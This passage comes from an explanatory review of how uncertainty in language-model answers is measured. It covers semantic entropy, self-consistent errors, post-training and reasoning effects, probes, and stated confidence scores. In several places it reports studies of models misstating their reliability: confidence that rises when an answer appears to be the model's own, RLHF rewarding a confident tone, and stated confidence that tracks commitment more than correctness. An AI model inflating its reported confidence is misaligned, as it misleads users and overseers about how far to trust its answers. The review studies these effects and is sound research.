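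If people's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, their collision probability is 0.38. A model whose answers split 92%, 7% and 1% has a collision probability of 0.85 and an R of 2.2. A model that chooses evenly among the three answers has an R of 0.88. This model is too varied because it gives the two less popular answers more often than people do.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Qwen. On questions from three large public opinion surveys, three of the four models had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to 1 on all three surveys. On CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote to solve set problems, the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. R initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with some models too narrow and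 others too varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards 1.

Their mathematics explains why supervised fine-tuning can err in either direction. If someone trains the same model many times on different samples of the target data, the average ratio for a given next token is

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 p·b) / C(p)

The variance measures how much the trained models' probabilities differ. The bias b is the average model's probability for each answer minus the target's, and p·b is the sum of each answer's bias times its target probability. The variance and the squared bias can only raise R, but the last term can be negative. For the model that chooses evenly among three answers, with no variance, the squared bias is 0.047 and the last term is −0.093. Together they lower the collision probability from 0.38 to 0.33.

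Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that learns its target closely enough must therefore also reproduce the target's variety.

This is consistent with the Olmo 3 results. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution of its examples, so examples from two similar models can narrow its range of answers, and examples from thousands of people can widen it. But widening the range this way requires many human answers to the same kind of question, and Skobelev and colleagues tried it only on small models. An R of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model gives each answer as often as people do. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers and the model splits 20%, 30% and 50% over the same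 three, R is still 1.

The result does not apply to preference optimization, where the reward and the KL penalty determine the target distribution. If that distribution is narrow, more preference data will only bring the model closer to it.

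## When a model gives the same wrong answer every time

If a model answers "Mercury" all ten times it is asked for the hottest planet, the answers form a single semantic cluster, and so do ten answers of "14 March" for Einstein's birthday. The entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 in both cases, so any score that depends only on how the samples differ must give both answers the same value, although "Mercury" is wrong.

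If the repeated answers to each question in a test are unanimous, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and a better clustering method can't change that.

If a model's samples agree completely on every question it gets wrong but not on every question it gets right, the AUROC falls below 0.5. Suppose the samples agree completely on only 80% of the questions it gets right. A randomly chosen right answer then ties with a wrong one 80% of the time and looks less reliable 20% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40.

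### How common these errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives at temperature 0 and repeats, in meaning, in all fifteen further samples. It calls every other wrong answer an inconsistent error.

They drew the fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unanimous answers more likely than at temperature 1. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the first has a probability of 94% at 0.5. The chance that all fifteen samples give that answer rises from about 4% to about 40%. Whether an error counts as self-consistent therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

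Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per hundred questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but repeated sampling misses half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

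To measure detection, the researchers built one test set in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors and another in which they were all inconsistent. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 with self-consistent errors and 0.88 with inconsistent ones. Across four models and both question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 with inconsistent ones.

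Much of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers sorted the errors by the same property that semantic entropy measures. The results for methods that do not compare samples are more informative. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent errors but only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. An answer that a model gives every time tends to have a high probability, whether or not it is right.

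### Post-training can hide an error

Post-training that sharpens a model's distribution can make an occasional mistake constant. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Ten samples will all be wrong only 0.6% of the time, so a tester will almost always see some disagreement. Raising both probabilities to the power 5 and rescaling them, as in the joke example, moves the wrong answer to 88%. Ten samples will then all be wrong 29% of the time.

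Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, looked for this effect in several open models. In the main test, Liu sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 40% of questions when Liu clustered them by the pairs of letters they shared, and on 79% when Liu clustered them by the similarity of their embeddings.

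On the first 200 questions, the letter-pair method found a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% with the post-trained model. Other post-trained models showed much less repetition.

| Model | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, post-trained | 4.0% |
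| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 1.0% |
| Tulu-3-8B, post-trained | 0.5% |

Liu attributes the collapse mainly to DPO, because the single-cluster rate in the Zephyr series rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. With 200 questions, the last two rates correspond to three and eight questions. The average number of clusters also fell by about the same amount at each stage, so the evidence for blaming DPO more than supervised fine-tuning is weak.

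The percentages also depend heavily on the clustering method. An entailment test like the one Kuhn and colleagues used put all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers in one cluster on only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions. For Mistral-7B, two embedding models gave single-cluster rates of 78% and 92% on a sample of 50 questions, although the letter-pair rate was 1.0%. The two embedding models barely agreed on which questions had more clusters (a correlation of 0.03). With so little agreement on individual questions, it is hard to know whether either measured sameness of meaning, though Liu treats their similar totals as independent confirmation.

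Answer length also affects the single-cluster rate. Liu cut off answers at 40 tokens in the main test. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 32% to 8%, as measured by the letter-pair method.

Liu's explanation for why semantic entropy fails on TruthfulQA is also incomplete. Liu blames single clusters, but the entailment version found few of them and still had an AUROC of only about 0.51. The other cause may be paraphrases that the test wrongly split into different clusters, or the popular myths in the benchmark.

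Liu's paper is a single-author preprint on open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to run on one desktop-class computer. Its most useful result is the comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-14B, because the clustering method and the compression were the same for both. This comparison is good evidence that post-training can remove disagreement between samples. The range from 0.5% to 28.5% is a reason to measure each model separately instead of assuming a typical rate.

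### Confident errors before and after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many about obscure people and things. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if that mean was at least 95%.

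The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061. The increase ranged from 10-fold for Mistral-Nemo-12B to 35-fold for Qwen3-8B. Part of this increase came from a general rise in confidence, since the post-trained models also gave more right answers with high confidence. But by the same counts, the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% after post-training.

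Huang and colleagues sampled each confident error ten more times at temperature 0.7, and the post-trained models repeated the same wrong name for 68.4% of them. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the post-trained ones. The 0.51 cannot be typical of all post-trained models, because Wang and Zhang found an average of 0.76 for four post-trained models on open-ended questions.

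The researchers also tested whether the chat template caused the extra errors. They gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, without the template, and the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The researchers conclude that changes to the models' weights explain most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for every model. LLaMA-3-8B's confident errors rose from 18 to 637 with the template but only to 108 without it, so the weight changes alone account for about 15% of its increase. The share is about a third for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B.

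Attempts to correct the errors after training had little effect. Huang and colleagues tried five methods, including a cautious prompt, a second turn in which the model reviewed its answer, and self-consistency voting. With settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the methods removed at most about 8% of the confident errors. Changing the training worked better. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, and the researchers capped that gap. In Mistral-7B, the cap reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

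### Unanimous answers to financial questions

Repeated errors also occur when the model is given the relevant document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. Three open models each answered about 6,100 questions at temperature 0, and Wang checked whether eight further samples at 0.7 gave the same number. The table shows the results. Values in the last two columns that Wang does not report are calculated from Wang's rounded shares.

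| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Other answers that were wrong | Errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 23% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 72% | 19% | 64% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 15% | 54% | 13% |

Agreement was useful for all three models, because unanimous answers were wrong much less often than the others. But a company that reviewed only the answers with some disagreement would miss 63% of Qwen3-8B's errors and 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three, but repeated sampling missed the largest share of its errors.

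Some of these errors occur when a model reads the right figures but applies the wrong operation, such as dividing by the wrong year's total. A model that misinterprets a question the same way each time will repeat the calculation and get the same wrong number.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models usually differ from other models both in their training and in whether they write out intermediate steps. Althoubi separated these two differences by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The full experiment covered eight model configurations and 74,944 samples, half of them from the two Qwen3 models.

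Turning reasoning on made matching wrong answers more common in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), including those on AIME and GPQA Diamond described earlier. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. Across the benchmark, the smaller model gave 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it.

If reasoning had no effect, the chance of all ten differences favouring it would be 1 in 1,024. That calculation treats the ten comparisons as independent, although they involve only two models. Four of the ten differences also had 95% intervals that included zero, so their consistent direction is much stronger evidence of an effect than the size of any one difference.

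Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison, because a reasoning model makes fewer errors and those that remain may come from harder problems where a particular mistake is likely. With reasoning on, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers on 25 MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with reasoning off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems, but in the other nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on.

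Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered, but reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which a vote could pick a wrong answer. Without reasoning, fewer than half the samples were right on an average of 37% of problems. With reasoning, the average fell to 14%, a 2.7-fold reduction. The reduction ranged from 1.4-fold on GPQA Diamond to 6.5-fold on AMC, another mathematics competition.

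These two effects nearly cancel out, which fits the earlier finding that voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. For example, a model without reasoning might be mostly wrong on 37 problems out of 100 and repeat one wrong answer on 14 of them. With reasoning, it might be mostly wrong on 14 and repeat one wrong answer on 7 of them. Reasoning would then halve the number of problems with a repeated wrong answer, but raise their share of the mostly wrong problems from about 38% to 50%.

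Althoubi also looked for direct harm to voting accuracy on problems where only a minority of samples were right. Voting still chose the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning configurations and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance (p = 0.10).

Turning reasoning on made agreement slightly less informative in these two models, but it remained a useful signal. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the smaller model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger. On the other four benchmarks combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger. Althoubi found no such disadvantage when comparing reasoning models with different models that do not reason.

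### Token probabilities

Even when all the samples agree, the model's probability of giving that answer can vary. Suppose a model gives the same short answer to one question with 90% probability and to another question with 99.9% probability. Ten samples will all match that answer about 35% of the time for the first question and 99% of the time for the second. When all ten match for both questions, the samples don't distinguish the two cases, but the token probabilities do. If each question has only one alternative answer, the entropies are 0.33 and 0.008 nats.

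Token entropy applies this calculation to the possible next tokens at each step and averages the results over the answer. It requires only one response, but the service must provide token probabilities. It also doesn't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording, so a model that gives similar probabilities to "It is" and "The answer is" gets a higher score.

Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60 on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten samples formed one letter-pair cluster, which is only slightly better than guessing. The results varied widely between subjects. In half of the 24 question categories Liu analysed, token entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

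Token entropy did better on the school maths problems in GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.72. But response length alone had an AUROC of 0.85, and adding entropy raised that by only 0.002. Harder problems tend to produce longer responses and more errors, so entropy may mostly have measured difficulty.

Reasoning can make token probabilities harder to interpret. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer's tokens raised the predicted chance that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but lowered it when reasoning was on. The reasoning has often settled the conclusion before the model writes it, so a high probability may mean only that the answer follows from the preceding text.

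### Internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to use these numbers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training a probe requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and using it requires access to the model's internals.

Tan and colleagues found that probes detected self-consistent errors better than any method based on the model's output alone. Adding the internal states of a second model, which read the first model's answer, improved the probes further. Wang found that, among the unanimous answers on FinQA, probes had an AUROC 0.13 to 0.15 higher than the best single output signal. The table summarizes these results.

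| Signal | Source | AUROC when the model repeats its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Tan and colleagues | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | Tan and colleagues | 0.46–0.63 |
| Token entropy | Liu | 0.60 |
| Best single signal from the model's output | Wang | 0.55–0.63 |
| Probe | Wang | 0.68–0.77 |
| Probe trained on a different question set | Tan and colleagues | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | Tan and colleagues | 0.75–0.86 |
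| Probe on two models, same question set | Tan and colleagues | 0.81–0.93 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Wang and Liu compared unanimous right answers with unanimous wrong ones, while Tan and colleagues did not require the right answers to be unanimous. Some questions also require recalling a fact, while others require calculating a ratio from a table.

Wang's figures should also be compared with a baseline higher than 0.5. In a pilot test on 800 FinQA questions, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached an AUROC of about 0.63, because surface features of the text, such as length, are related to whether an answer is right. Compared with that baseline, a probe on a trained model adds little at 0.68 and a moderate amount at 0.77. A probe trained on FinQA and used on another set of financial questions, or the reverse, lost between 0.07 and 0.16 in AUROC.

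Even a modest signal can help reviewers choose which answers to check. If they could check only 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers on FinQA, they would catch 45% of the errors by choosing answers with the probe, 37% by using the model's own judgment of its answers, and 20% by choosing at random.

Huang and colleagues were less optimistic about internal states. They converted each layer's numbers into a prediction of the next token and found that confident right and confident wrong answers in Mistral-7B emerged at about the same late layers, with no earlier sign of which answers would be wrong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the probe results, because a probe can also use patterns that don't correspond to a particular next token.

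### Changed wording

Someone who can see only a model's answers can still reword the question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used rewording to sort confident errors into two groups. If any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting produced the right answer, they inferred that the model had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it. If none did, the model probably lacked the knowledge or could not access it. They call this second group confabulations, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next.

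In tests with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, about ten were enough to classify most errors the same way as the full set. Adding paraphrases can only shrink the group of questions the model gets wrong under every paraphrase, so the size of that group is always an upper limit on the number of questions the model cannot answer.

Even when an error could be corrected, usually only a small share of paraphrases produced the right answer. The median share was 17% for the main Gemma-family model and 13% for the main Llama-family model. At 15%, ten paraphrases would produce at least one right answer about 80% of the time, but on average only one or two of the ten would be right, so a vote over them would usually still choose the wrong answer. Rewording is useful because when the answers disagree, the tester knows to look up the right one.

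For errors in the second group, the model is wrong under every paraphrase, although its wrong answer may change. If the answer doesn't change, rewording the question doesn't reveal the error either. Ganesh and colleagues found that errors on popular myths mostly behaved this way when they varied the prompt. Kim and colleagues report that signals from a model's internal states were more informative about the second group than those from its output.

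### Outside evidence

A second model is often the cheapest source of outside evidence. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This figure is not directly comparable with Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 71% of the questions they both missed. Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly, and their questions had no fixed options, whereas Ding's had only three wrong options to choose from.

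Retrieved documents can help even when several models share a mistake. In a small test on 100 HotpotQA questions, Liu compared a model's answers with and without them. With the documents, the answers' overlap with the correct ones rose from 0.12 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Token entropy did not predict which questions would benefit (AUROC 0.49), so a system that searched only when the model seemed uncertain would have missed many of them.

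Retrieval does not correct every error. Kim and colleagues found that the errors hardest to fix, even with outside knowledge, were those that persisted across every paraphrase. The financial errors in Wang's study occurred with the relevant filing already in the prompt, so those answers need a person to check the calculation or a program to repeat it, rather than another document.

### Evidence from 2026 frontier models

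None of these studies tested how model size, post-training or reasoning affects the leading commercial models of 2026. The largest model Tan and colleagues used had 72 billion parameters, and the others worked mostly with models of 3 to 32 billion. The probe and token entropy results don't come from the leading commercial models either. Companies rarely release the base versions or internal states of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on them. Bahuguna tried to switch a commercial model's reasoning on and off, but Althoubi reports that the service accepted the setting without applying it.

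Ding's small check, which included Claude Opus 4.7, and Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 give some direct evidence that newer commercial models repeat their errors. Neither shows whether repeated errors are becoming a larger share of all errors as models improve. To find out, researchers would need to ask successive models the same questions, take the same number of samples, and count wrong answers that are the same in every sample separately from those that vary.

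## Asking a model how confident it is

When ten samples all agree, their spread is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. The model's confidence score can still differ between such questions, and obtaining it can take as little as one response.

### Ways to ask

| Way of asking | Sample prompt | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| A number with the answer | "Answer the question. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct." | The text of one response |
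| A number in a fresh conversation | "Here are a question and a proposed answer. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct?" | The text of two responses |
| P(True) | "Here are a question and a proposed answer. Is the answer correct? Reply True or False." | A second call that returns token probabilities |
| Several candidates | "Give your four best guesses, each with the probability that it is correct." | The text of one response |

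In the first prompt, the answer should come before the score, because a score that comes first can't depend on what the answer says. *LLM Microscope* (2025) deliberately asked for a score from 0 to 100 without an answer. Such a score rates the question rather than a particular answer.

A tester can also ask for the score in a second message, but the conversation then still contains the model's answer and any reasoning. When *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) used a fresh conversation, it included only the question and the final answer, leaving out the reasoning, any earlier score and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

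P(True) uses the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next token:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If "True" has a probability of 72% and "False" has 8%, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.90. Not every commercial service provides these probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models do not, as Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Confidence*, but Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) calculated P(True) for GPT-5.2 in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

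A model can also state its confidence in words instead of numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten classes, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%. The tester can then convert each class to a number by taking the midpoint of its range.

### Findings from 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. They also trained a predictor of whether a model knows an answer before it gives one, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Kadavath's paper and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) for the finding that base models' token probabilities are usually well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse.

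Tian and colleagues (2023) found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Jhang (2026) reports in *Hearsay or Fact?* that asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers instead of one lowered the calibration error on SciQ and TruthfulQA but raised it on TriviaQA. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In their tests, asking for several guesses also reduced calibration error.

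These studies measured expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, such as 80–90%, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

Post-training damages calibration, yet post-trained models can state a usable confidence. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Suppose a base model's token probabilities have a calibration error of 5 points, and after post-training the error is 20 points for token probabilities and 12 for stated confidence. Comparing token probabilities before and after post-training shows that their calibration got worse, while comparing the two measures after post-training shows that stated confidence is better calibrated.

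Later work confirms that post-training makes token probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The average calibration error was 6% for the base versions and 22% for the post-trained ones, and most of the increase came from the training itself rather than the chat template.

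Whether stated confidence is a better signal than token probabilities now depends on the test. In the same six post-trained models, stated percentages had an average error of 61%. That comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so the stated percentages did not have to add up to 100%, as the options' token probabilities automatically do.

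*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four non-reasoning models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found the opposite order for Qwen3-32B on four text-classification tasks, with 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.66 for stated confidence. A tester with access to both measures should compare them on labelled questions typical of the intended use.

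### Why scores are too high

Recent models still have large calibration errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, report an average error of 35% for the stated confidence of eight open models on four mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3.2's error was between 32% and 40%.

Underconfidence may explain part of this. Qwen3-8B got 84% of MATH-500 right but had a calibration error of 48%. Overconfidence can account for at most 16 points of that error, because only 16% of the answers were wrong. The rest must come from confidence scores that were too low, unless the researchers measured calibration on a different mix of right and wrong answers.

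Post-training is one source of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. RLHF then trains the language model to sound confident.

Scores also rise when the answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each option of a multiple-choice question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. On MMLU, placing it in the assistant's turn raised the six open models' average confidence by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points.

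If the models were mainly deferring to the user, the difference would be reversed. The wording may explain part of the difference, though, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the open models' average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the models were asked for their confidence. The change takes little effort, but the lower error doesn't show that the scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because lowering all the scores improves calibration when they are too high.

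Other text in the conversation can also affect the scores. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had models score the same partial reasoning with and without additional context, and on average they scored it lower without the context. Scores from different conversations are therefore comparable only if the surrounding text is the same.

### Rival answers that add up to more than 100%

Only one option in a multiple-choice question can be right, so the model's confidence ratings for the four options should add up to 100%. In the MMLU test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. When the answer was in the user's message, the average total was still between 135% and 243%.

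*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) suggests that when a model has little information about a subject, merely including a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. For example, the model might assign a 60% probability to a person being born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the same person being born in 1990.

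To test this, they measured Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The summed confidence per question had a higher mean and median for questions the model had answered wrongly. A high total therefore suggests that the model's answer may be wrong, even when the score for that answer looks normal.

Their correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total, or by 1 if the total is lower:

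corrected confidence = confidence / max(1, total confidence)

If the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 40% to 1985, the total is 160%, and dividing by that total gives a corrected confidence of 37.5% in 1980. Candidates can overlap, as "1980" and "March 1980" do, so the method uses an entailment model to reduce the weight of duplicates and of candidates that don't contradict the main answer.

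The full method, called DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of samples that support the answer. It did better with ten calls than agreement between samples did with 100. The two parts carry different information, since Qwen3-8B's most probable answer was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

Asking for all the candidates in one response takes fewer queries, but Jhang notes that their probabilities also often add up to more than 100%. A tester can apply the same division to these probabilities.

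### Bunched scores

When asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, models use very few of the 101 possible values. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to label film-review extracts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and give a confidence score for each label. It used only eight different scores across the whole dataset, and gave a score of exactly 95 more than half the time. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave a score of 100 to over 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

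When many answers share the same confidence score, a user has fewer thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, rejecting the lowest-scoring 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the user had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold lay between the two.

Researchers often compare methods by plotting accuracy on the remaining answers against the share rejected, then measuring the area under the curve. When many answers have the same score, the area depends on how the curve is drawn between points, and this can change which method seems best. Suppose a method gives every answer the same score and 70% of the answers are right. The user can only keep everything, with 70% accuracy, or reject everything, which counts as 100% accuracy by convention. A straight line between those two points gives an area of 0.85, although no threshold offers the accuracies along the line. A stepped curve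 that stays at 70% until the end gives 0.70.

The table shows the average areas for Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets.

| Method | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | Answers with one of the five most common scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Two candidates with probabilities | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
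| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement among samples falls from first place to last. The token probabilities are not bunched, so their area is the same either way. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepped version, which counts only results that a user could obtain.

If the service provides token probabilities, the tester can get more finely spaced scores by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 70% and 8 with probability 30%, and the units digit is certain to be 5, the score is 10 × 8.7 + 5 = 92 instead of 95. Averaging raised the stepped area from 0.713 to 0.736 without another call to the model. On SST-2, it raised the number of distinct scores from eight to 630.

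Jhang tried a remedy that needs only text. The model gave five estimates of the same probability, with a weight for each, and Jhang took their weighted average. Compared with asking for one estimate, this reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in all 15 model configurations. But in most of them, the averages also moved less than single estimates when the model received new evidence. The questions had no known true probabilities, so the results do not show whether the averages were more accurate.

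### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran had models answer questions and give a confidence score for each answer. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median gap in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence stated in verbal classes and 0.20 for confidence stated as a number, but only 0.02 for token probabilities.

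The gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer whose confidence is below some cutoff. Its confidence would then predict its choices well even if it reflected only evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The rest still predicted the model's choice, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. So a high confidence score is partly a prediction that the model will stick to its answer.

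Asking a model about things other than its confidence may be more useful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and language. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals and, last, confidence. The researchers reversed the effort scale because high effort ratings tended to accompany wrong answers.

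Effort or ability predicted errors best for most models. On the standard tasks, the best rating had an AUROC 10 points higher than confidence for the commercial models and 8 points higher for the open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 7 and 9 points. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of the seven ratings was chosen after seeing the results and so couldn't do worse than confidence. The better evidence is how often effort predicted errors best across different models and domains.

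Effort ratings worked best on tasks that required reasoning. Ability and confidence ratings more often did best on factual recall, where a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Effort ratings also exaggerated accuracy less than confidence ratings did. A simple average of all seven ratings did worse than confidence alone, while a formula fitted to labelled answers did better.

In another experiment, models could decline hard tasks after considering one or more of these ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28% of tasks when it had to answer all of them. On the tasks it chose to answer, its accuracy was 35% when it considered confidence, 39% when it considered effort, and 42% when it considered effort, ability and confidence together. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, accuracy rose only from 52% to 53%, because it rarely declined the tasks it would have got wrong.

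In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models how likely their answers to 100 medical questions were to be wrong. Prompting the models to reflect in a structured way did not significantly improve these estimates. Telling them how difficult each question was did help, but the researchers judged the estimates against a target they had calculated partly from the same difficulty figures, so some of the improvement came from the scoring method itself.

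### Training a model to assess itself

Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They first had each model try every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one try was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. During reinforcement learning, the model received +1 for deciding to solve a solvable question or to pass an unsolvable one to the stronger system, and −1 for the opposite decisions.

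The researchers scored the decisions from 0 to 1 with macro F1, which gives equal weight to both kinds of decision. For Qwen3-4B, training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. The trained model's maths decisions, made before it answered, scored slightly higher than a test based on agreement among five full answers (0.78).

Supervised fine-tuning on the labels alone often badly damaged the models' ability to solve problems. On average, the models kept 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science, compared with about 100% in both after reinforcement learning. Adding written explanations to the fine-tuning examples prevented most of the loss, but the models' decisions were usually less accurate than after reinforcement learning.

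The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and a choice between solving a problem and passing it on is less detailed than a confidence score. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Damani and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to train calibrated confidence directly, but say the study only partly examined how this affected solving ability.

### Recalibrating a score

If a model's confidence scores rank its answers well but are much too high, a tester can correct them using questions with known answers. Suppose the model answers 200 such questions.

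| Stated score | Answers | Right answers | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 95 | 80 | 56 | 70% |
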